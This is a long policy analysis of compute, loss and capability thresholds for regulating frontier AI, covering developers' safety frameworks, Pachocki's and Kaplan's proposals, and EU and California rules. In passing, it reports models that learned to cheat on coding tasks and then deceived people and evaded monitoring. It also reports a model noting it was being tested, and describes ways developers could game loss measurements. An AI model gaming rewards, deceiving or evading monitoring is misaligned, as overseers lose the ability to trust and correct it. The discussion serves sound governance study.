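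A limit on inference compute would need its own unit, because adding inference to the training total would not help. The example model performs about 4×10^11 operations for each token it generates, so even 100 million tokens on one task take 4×10^19 FLOP, about two millionths of its pretraining compute. The total across all customers would be large, but it would measure the model's popularity. At a trillion tokens a day, the model would match its pretraining compute every 45 days, whether people were asking for recipes or for malware.

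Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that no good unit exists for counting inference compute. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, perhaps for a different user, so it's unclear where a run begins and ends. Several people can also work on the same problem in parallel, knowingly or not. If an agent learns as it works, inference is hard to separate from training. And researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference than with training, because the answer depends on the method, the model and the difficulty of the task. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a roughly linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute, but the best method in their theory also changes with the task and the model.

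Liu and colleagues' results show that parallel work is even harder to control. On the packing problem, three shorter sessions did better than one long one, so a cap of 40 million tokens per session would not have hindered the agents. A determined user could spread the attempts over several accounts and pick the best result.

Ord objects that an inference limit would not serve the purpose of a training threshold, which is to separate models that might be dangerous from those that aren't. The same model would be above the limit for one customer and below it for another, so the law would be regulating uses rather than models.

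Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human approval. If experience shows that sequences of, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take 100, and the limit rises as evidence accumulates. Developers would tell the regulator which actions an agent can take, its limit and the evidence for that limit. This avoids counting computing operations, but it has the same weakness when work is divided among agents. Osogami has no solution for agents that contribute to the same outcome without coordinating, and accepts that sequence length does not directly measure risk.

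### What cloud providers can monitor now

Some of these objections are weaker if the aim is to detect heavy use rather than forbid it. A regulator could ask providers to report any account that used more than a certain number of tokens in a month. An account and a month are easy to define, unlike a run. The regulator would not need to know exactly how much capability each extra token adds, because a report would only prompt a closer look. Users could still split work among accounts, but providers could try to link those accounts through payment details or identity checks.

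*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, based mainly on the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in May 2026. It finds that 15 already have a basis in commercial products. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Commercial basis exists | Counting tokens per request, including reasoning tokens; tracing requests to accounts; rate limits; suspending access |
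| Two to three years | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran; logs of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active |
| Five to ten years | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | Measuring the energy used by each request |

Providers built the tools in the first row for billing and preventing abuse, so regulators would have to adapt them. Providers know which account sent a request, but they don't check identities as thoroughly as a bank does. Regulators also couldn't tell a hospital analysing records from a group planning an attack by looking at token counts. Reading the requests would show the difference, but it would intrude on privacy much more than inspecting a training run. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and disagreed on two, each time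 by one step.

Ansari rates 13 of the 20 tools adequate against evasion by users with few resources, three against users with many, and none against a state that runs the models itself. Open models are the other large gap, because no provider counts the tokens when someone downloads the weights and runs them on private hardware.

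## Effective-compute triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Legal thresholds based on raw operations don't account for gains from better algorithms. In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers published voluntary safety frameworks meant to account for those gains. Each developer planned to retest its models for dangerous abilities whenever their effective compute had grown by a set factor, which was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind.

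These multiples determined only when a developer had to test. The choice of safeguards depended on separate capability thresholds, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model could exceed the multiple but need no new safeguards because it did badly on the dangerous tasks.

### The first versions

The earliest of these policies came from Anthropic (2023), which grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, for signs that it needed the next level's protections. It would also test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a new pretraining run. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's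 protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Since a model can improve a good deal between tests, Anthropic wanted a buffer of about sixfold in effective compute between the first warning signs and danger. Suppose a model first shows warning signs at an effective compute of E and becomes dangerous at 6E. In the worst case, Anthropic tests it just below E, finds nothing and tests it again just below 4E. The model would then need another 1.5-fold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

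OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including each time effective compute more than doubled and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework did not define effective compute or set a calendar interval for testing. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would leave no margin in the worst case if the buffer were the size of Anthropic's.

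How often a multiple triggers a test depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimates the growth at the frontier between 2018 and May 2024. Training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and better post-training, by an informal estimate, a factor of 3:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The table gives the time between tests at that rate and at the rate of about 12-fold a year without the post-training factor.

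| Developer | Multiple | At 35-fold a year | At 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 6.0 months | 8.7 months |

At either rate, a rule requiring tests every three months would usually trigger one before effective compute had grown fourfold or sixfold, so the multiple mattered mainly when a developer made an unusually large jump.

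### How to calculate the multiple

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equal to training the baseline model with K times as much compute. It planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to dangerous abilities, such as code and science. It did not publish a formula, but the definition implies roughly these steps:

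1. Choose a baseline model and a set of test text.
2. Train smaller models with the baseline's methods to find out how loss on that text falls as compute grows.
3. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
4. Use the curve to find how much compute the baseline's methods would have needed to reach that loss, and divide it by the compute the baseline used.

If loss follows a simple power law with exponent α, the last step becomes:

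K = (baseline loss ÷ new loss)^(1/α)

Suppose the example model's developer pretrains a successor with 2.7×10^25 FLOP, which is 1.5 times as much as before, and gets an 8% lower loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.054:

K = (1 ÷ 0.92)^(1/0.054) ≈ 4.7

Under Anthropic's old rule, the developer would have to test the successor. Larger size accounts for a factor of 1.5, and better methods and data account for the remaining factor of 3.1. The raw training compute is only 27% of the threshold in California's SB 53, so that law would not apply.

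The result depends heavily on the curve's exponent. With an exponent of 0.15, which Pistillo and Villalobos used, the same 8% fall gives a multiple of 1.7, which is too small to require a test even under OpenAI's twofold trigger. A developer would fit its own exponent, but it would have to use smaller runs and extrapolate to sizes at which it had never trained a model with the old methods.

The multiple also depends on the test text. If the successor's loss is 8% lower on code but 4% lower on biology papers, the multiple is 4.7 on code and 2.1 on biology. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each dataset.

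The developer must also choose the baseline. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, so small improvements added up until they triggered another assessment. If it had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could have released three in a row, each a threefold improvement on the last and 27-fold in total, without a full assessment.

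Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to include in effective compute. Anthropic originally defined the term to cover improvements in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. By 2025 the definition covered only pretrained models, and Anthropic admitted that it had no metric for the rest, so it used elapsed time to measure progress in fine-tuning, prompting and agent software. Applying Epoch AI's rough estimate that reasoning training alone is worth a factor of about 3.2 would raise the successor's lower multiple from 1.7 to 5.6, enough to require a test. But the factor for a dangerous ability could be much higher or lower.

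A trigger based only on pretraining loss would miss gains from post-training. If post-training makes a model far more capable but leaves its pretraining loss unchanged, the effective-compute multiple is 1, whatever the exponent. OpenAI's framework could still have required a test if the company considered the new training method a major algorithmic breakthrough. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the calendar rule had to cover this kind of progress.

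### How Anthropic changed its triggers

Anthropic first revised the triggers in October 2024. It kept the fourfold effective-compute multiple but lengthened the interval from three months to six, because testing every three months had forced its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it concluded that evaluation science was too immature for it to predict how large a buffer should be.

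Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of these revisions, including its own review of the first year. According to that review, its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and some lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and staff relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. The delay is a small matter, but the lack of an established buffer is more serious because the buffer was what made it safe to leave a fourfold gap between tests.

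The revised policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month, and then had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the threshold as crossed and strengthen its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment before either trigger applied.

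On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, no longer uses the fourfold multiple or the six-month rule as a trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed Anthropic models and any internal models that Anthropic thinks pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic must describe the tests it ran, the safeguards it uses and the remaining risk.

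Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis between scheduled reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish. The policy sets no number for "significantly", so Anthropic's own judgement of capability has replaced the compute multiple. The calendar rule remains, with intervals no longer than before.

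The changelog gives no specific reason for dropping the multiple. Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot control the risk from the whole industry. It argued that the world might end up less safe if it paused while less careful competitors continued. It therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary posted the same day, predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", though Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The argument about competitors explains why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but not why it changed the testing schedule. It may have changed the schedule because effective compute, as Anthropic defined it by 2025, left out post-training.

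### OpenAI and practice across the industry

OpenAI had been more explicit about its reasons when it revised its framework in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", so it wanted evaluations that it could scale up and run more frequently. The revised *Preparedness Framework* no longer has the twofold trigger. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to smaller updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

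Testing at every major release is easy to understand, and outsiders can see whether a release came with test results, but it happens later than testing during training. If a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, a rule based only on releases doesn't cover that period. The 2025 framework partly addresses this by including internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, finds the newer one more sensibly structured but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards rarely specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

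OpenAI and Anthropic now keep legal compute thresholds separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements and depends on the compute thresholds in the law, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A model can therefore fall under a company's own policy without meeting the legal compute threshold.

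Raw compute still plays a modest role in how companies decide which models to assess. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on its members' practices, lists the frameworks of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some developers set a FLOP threshold below which a model can skip a capability assessment, unless it has specialised abilities, for instance from training mostly on biological sequences. For larger runs, staff consider whether the model will be a major launch, how much compute it will need, what kinds of input it can handle and whether it uses significantly better algorithms, known as "compute multipliers".

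During training, developers can watch loss on scientific text and scores on quick benchmarks for unexpected jumps. These automated comparisons take days, while tests of specific dangerous skills can take a couple of weeks. This monitoring does much of what an effective-compute trigger was meant to do without reducing the evidence to one number. It also gives the staff who make the decision more discretion and leaves the public without a set multiple of effective compute to hold them to.

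### Tracking capability against its trend

Effective compute had a second role in Anthropic's 2025 policy. One capability threshold concerned AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and Anthropic defined it as a year in which effective compute grew as much as it had in two average years from 2018 to 2024. Because growth multiplies, two years of progress means squaring the annual factor:

35² ≈ 1,200

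Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000. The threshold's definition depended heavily on the informal post-training factor of 3, which was the least certain input. A factor of 2 would have given about 550, and a factor of 5 nearly 3,500.

In the 2026 policy, Anthropic measures the acceleration in "aggregate capabilities" instead. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly come largely from AI doing the research, rather than from more staff or compute. Effective compute appears only in an example, where a normal year brings a ninefold increase and a year at double speed would bring an increase of about 81-fold.

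Anthropic tracks aggregate capability with its own version of Epoch AI's index, and the speedup it measures depends heavily on how it fits the trend. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores and tried several dates for the break between them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The first increase is just short of a doubling and the second is far more than one, although the line after the break rests on very few models.

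The threshold also depends on what caused the jump, which Anthropic attributed to human research. It did not publish the details, so outsiders largely had to trust its explanation. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the older trend of 13.6 points a year, equivalent to about five months of progress. The next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence of whether the frontier had slowed again.

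In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again so that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that other factors might keep slowing research by as much as AI sped it up, so the overall trend could continue. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

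An index captures gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss misses. Epoch AI also publishes its own version, so outsiders can compare it with Anthropic's, which they could never do for effective compute. But Anthropic's scores include internal benchmarks, and the company still has to decide where a trend begins and what caused a departure from it.

### When the tests cannot give an answer

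A trigger is useful only if the tests it leads to can settle the question. That had become hard by February 2026, just before the rewrite, when Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's assessment in *Claude Opus 4.6* and concluded that releasing the model was right but that the assessment process was breaking down.

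The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the ability. On one task, it made code for AI chips run 427 times faster, above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic had set as equivalent to 40 hours of work by a human expert. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher even after three months of improvements to its tools and software, three thought it likely with such improvements, and two thought it already could.

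Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count was zero out of 16. Mowshowitz suspects that the follow-up reminded people how important it was not to answer yes. The survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have answered no without ruling it out. Anthropic conceded that ruling out this threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

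Outside testers had little time to fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model over three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not reach a formal assessment because the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo had too little time to work out what the model's good behaviour meant. A more sensitive trigger would not have helped, since Anthropic had already decided to test the model.

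### Better algorithms against outside checks

An effective-compute trigger has two clear advantages over a fixed number of operations. It counts better algorithms, as the successor model shows, and it doesn't go out of date as 10^25 can, because it measures growth since the last test. These are strong reasons for a company to use it when deciding whether its own models have changed enough to need retesting.

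The disadvantages are greater for a regulator. An inspector can compare a declared compute total with chip records and the model's size. To check a reported increase in effective compute, the inspector would need the test text, the weights given to each dataset, the losses of both models and the smaller runs behind the scaling curve. Developers keep most of this secret, and they have to keep the test text private so that no model trains on it. Each company also uses its own baseline, so a fourfold increase at Anthropic may not be equivalent to one at OpenAI.

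The developer also controls the method. In 2025, Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric. Its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer decided what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous. An outside party was to review compliance about once a year, but only for whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find a missed test date but would not have to judge whether the chosen exponent or datasets were sensible.

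When the multiple only triggered a test, a developer gained little by choosing a method that gave a low result. The developer would avoid perhaps a month of work, and the calendar rule would soon require a test anyway. If a law attached reporting duties, security requirements and fines to the same multiple, the choice between exponents of 0.054 and 0.15 could be worth a lot of money.

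## Limits based on pretraining loss and measured capability

To calculate effective compute, a developer measures a model's loss and converts it into an equivalent amount of training compute. The conversion is much of what could be disputed. When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed limits that apply directly to loss, without the conversion.

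### Pachocki's proposal

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit, set by pretraining loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

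Pachocki left it to the industry to choose the number for the first limit, and several OpenAI employees soon stressed that the idea was not yet a specific proposal. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and suggested discussing it under the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to set safety standards.

The main advantage over a FLOP count is that loss falls when methods improve. Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, where the company's unreleased model stands at 0.732. Under the 2020 scaling law, closing that gap through size alone would take about 2.3 times the compute:

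(0.732 ÷ 0.70)^(1/0.054) ≈ 2.3

Nesov estimated that new methods in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. After another year like that, OpenAI could reach the loss limit of 0.70 with a smaller run than its last one. A regulator who measured loss would see that the model had reached the limit, even though counting operations would show a smaller run.

Setting a loss limit also doesn't require choosing a baseline model or an exponent, the two choices that made effective compute so uncertain, though someone still has to choose the test text. For given weights and a given text, the loss has one value. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce it. A benchmark score, by contrast, can depend heavily on how many tokens the tester allows.

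### The difficulties Pachocki names

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties from Pachocki's post. The three write for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

One difficulty with a limit on pretraining loss is comparing models from different companies. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Claude models have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Calculating loss per character instead of per token would fix this. The companies would also need to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily.

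Loss is also hard to translate into results on practical tests. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70 will be. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) identifies part of the difficulty: the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because greater confidence can outweigh extra mistakes. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% gets every question right, with a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions in ten and 40% on the tenth gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

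A limit on pretraining loss would not stop gains made outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of these gains for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. If it also holds for the leading companies, freezing loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

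Ivanov is not confident that it carries over, particularly because a cap would change what developers do. They would move staff and compute into post-training, which could push progress above half speed, but they might instead run out of improvements that the existing pretrained models can support. Larsen and colleagues lean towards faster progress. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

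The last difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on OpenAI's test text. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove 39% of the avoidable error if that minimum were 0.65, but only 7% if it were 0.30. (The 2.3-fold estimate above assumes a minimum of zero.) Developers therefore can't tell how large a step each limit allows. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this, or about the distance between loss and practical tests, because both problems concern when to slow down, and they think it is already time to do so.

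### Gaming and unused progress

A developer normally wants the lowest loss it can get, but under a loss limit it benefits if its model measures worse than it really is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text then makes its loss infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would spot that trick immediately. For subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, some cases would remain unclear, because a company might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could alter the measured loss. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could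 easily raise a model's loss while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than loss.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about progress that developers discover but don't use. Under a loss limit, researchers could keep finding better methods, and someone who ignores the limit could get them through theft or a leak. Even without theft or a leak, progress could jump when the limit lifted. If methods improved threefold while OpenAI waited at a loss of 0.70, a run of the same size would then immediately reach about 0.66, past the whole range that Pachocki singled out.

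Even so, they think the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, a role Pachocki does not assign in the post. They point out that almost any slowdown leaves some progress unused, and that the delay still provides extra time. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose restricting research directly by capping the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

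A cap on capabilities research needs a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) attempts one that deliberately errs towards counting too much. The cap would apply to a company's whole research programme, so it would not identify which models should face legal duties.

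### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing limits on it. The Japanese site oaoage summarises these drawbacks in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. This flaw is serious for a limit based on loss alone, but less serious for Pachocki's full proposal, which also calls for "other measurements".

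A developer can also change the measured value through its training setup or the format of the evaluation. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about gaming, but such changes need not involve bad faith. A company that changed its training mix for ordinary commercial reasons could end up further from the limit.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) explains in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a model that finds a loophole in the scoring during reinforcement learning can learn to exploit it. In research Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations they had not encountered in training.

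That experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce dangerous habits, but not that a capability gain from reinforcement learning is riskier than an equal gain from pretraining, as the objection requires. Researchers are only beginning to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published the day before Kaplan's reply with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to quantify which training pressures make a trait more common. It describes the existing discussion as dominated by qualitative arguments. Better pretraining also carries risks, since Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as loss falls.

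In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were aligned. These decisions followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The hold is a small working example of the kind of gate Pachocki wants, except that OpenAI alone decided how much evidence was enough.

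### Kaplan's alternative

Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan now proposes using several measures together: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

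Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track key figures, including the share of research that AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

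Overall capability is the easiest of Kaplan's measures to quantify, but the resulting number is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available during a test can shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. An index that combines many benchmarks averages out some of this noise but adds its own modelling assumptions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. Such unequal steps matter a good deal for a rule about the speed of progress, but would matter little for a fixed limit, which only requires that stronger models score higher.

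AI's contribution to research is harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how far AI was accelerating its research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still state its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. If a legal duty depended on such an assessment, a company could reasonably dispute almost any finding.

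### Whether a law could use these measures

A developer has to be able to tell in advance whether a legal trigger will cover its next model, and outsiders have to be able to check the answer. Training compute meets both requirements fairly well, because developers plan it and chip records provide evidence of how much they used.

A limit based on pretraining loss can give advance notice, because developers can forecast loss from smaller runs. They can also measure it repeatedly during a large run and stop before they reach the limit. Under the 2020 scaling law, a 1% error in the loss forecast corresponds to an error of about 20% in compute, within the 30% margin the European Commission accepts for compute estimates. However, a regulator could not make the forecast alone, because it depends on the developer's unpublished methods.

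Checking a finished model's loss would take little compute. Running the example model over 10 million tokens of test text takes 4×10^18 FLOP, or about three hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak throughput. Verifying that the developer had submitted the right model and had not degraded its score would take more work, because the auditor would need access to weights, code and training data. Neither the EU's compute declaration nor California's transparency report provides that access. The auditor would also have to keep the test text secret from every developer.

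Kaplan's measures give developers less notice of whether a model will be covered. A developer learns a model's overall capability only after post-training, and better tools can raise it again after release. AI's contribution to research is a measure of a company at a particular time, so it could trigger duties for the company, but the company could not use it to determine whether a planned model will be covered.

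Pachocki's limits pose a further problem for lawmakers, because a law that stops development must also say when development may resume. "A successor to CoT monitors" is a research goal, so legislators would have to specify how reliable the successor must be, on which models, and who decides. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. A law that only required developers to report to an auditor when loss fell below a set level would not need a condition for resuming, and setting the level wrongly would do much less harm.

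## How a threshold can legally be changed

Replacing compute with loss or measured capability would mean rewriting the law. Changing only the number can be much simpler, depending on who has the power to do it. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, and the Legislature has to pass a new law to make it.

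### Delegated acts in the EU

A delegated act is secondary legislation through which the Commission amends or supplements details of a law that Parliament and the Council have passed. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. It decides when an update is necessary, and nobody else can start the procedure.

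Article 97 sets out the steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from every member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can reject the act but not amend it.
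4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and better hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing lets more companies cross the threshold but doesn't make a run of a given size riskier. They also criticise the article for omitting better knowledge of which models are dangerous and changes in how well society copes with them. Since the article only gives examples, the Commission could probably consider both.

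Governments and companies were already pressing for a change by mid-2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep this separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

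*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to adopt a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. The paper must date from after 2 May, because it complains that the EU's code of practice, due that day, was late. By then, even an act adopted immediately would probably have taken effect by 2 August only if Parliament and the Council gave up part of the three months they have to object.

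The Commission did not act that year. In February 2026 it listed its priorities for secondary legislation under the AI Act in an internal note. They included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models as posing systemic risk. Those criteria matter most for capable models below the threshold. No amendment had taken effect by 27 July 2026, and any act adopted after early September would normally still be open to objection in early December.

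### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to recommend whether and how to update the law's main definitions. The definition of a frontier model is meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The Department also reviews which developers the law covers. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, from the State of California's register of agency reports, gives no end date for the yearly reports.

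The statute lists what the Department must take into account:

- whether a company can tell before it trains or deploys a model that the law will cover it, with earlier answers preferred
- how complex it is to work out whether a model or company is covered, with simpler tests preferred
- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
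- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules

A compute threshold does fairly well on the first three, and better overall than a limit on pretraining loss or measured capability.

The Department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. This could conflict with the other criteria. President Trump's June 2026 order identifies covered frontier models through classified tests of their hacking abilities. An executive order is arguably neither a law nor a regulation, but if a federal agency wrote the same approach into a regulation, developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered, and outsiders could not verify the result.

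The Department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed information about its training totals, which is some of the most relevant evidence on whether SB 53's definition still covers the frontier. Commenters could not have known about it, and the Department had four weeks to consider it before its first report was due.

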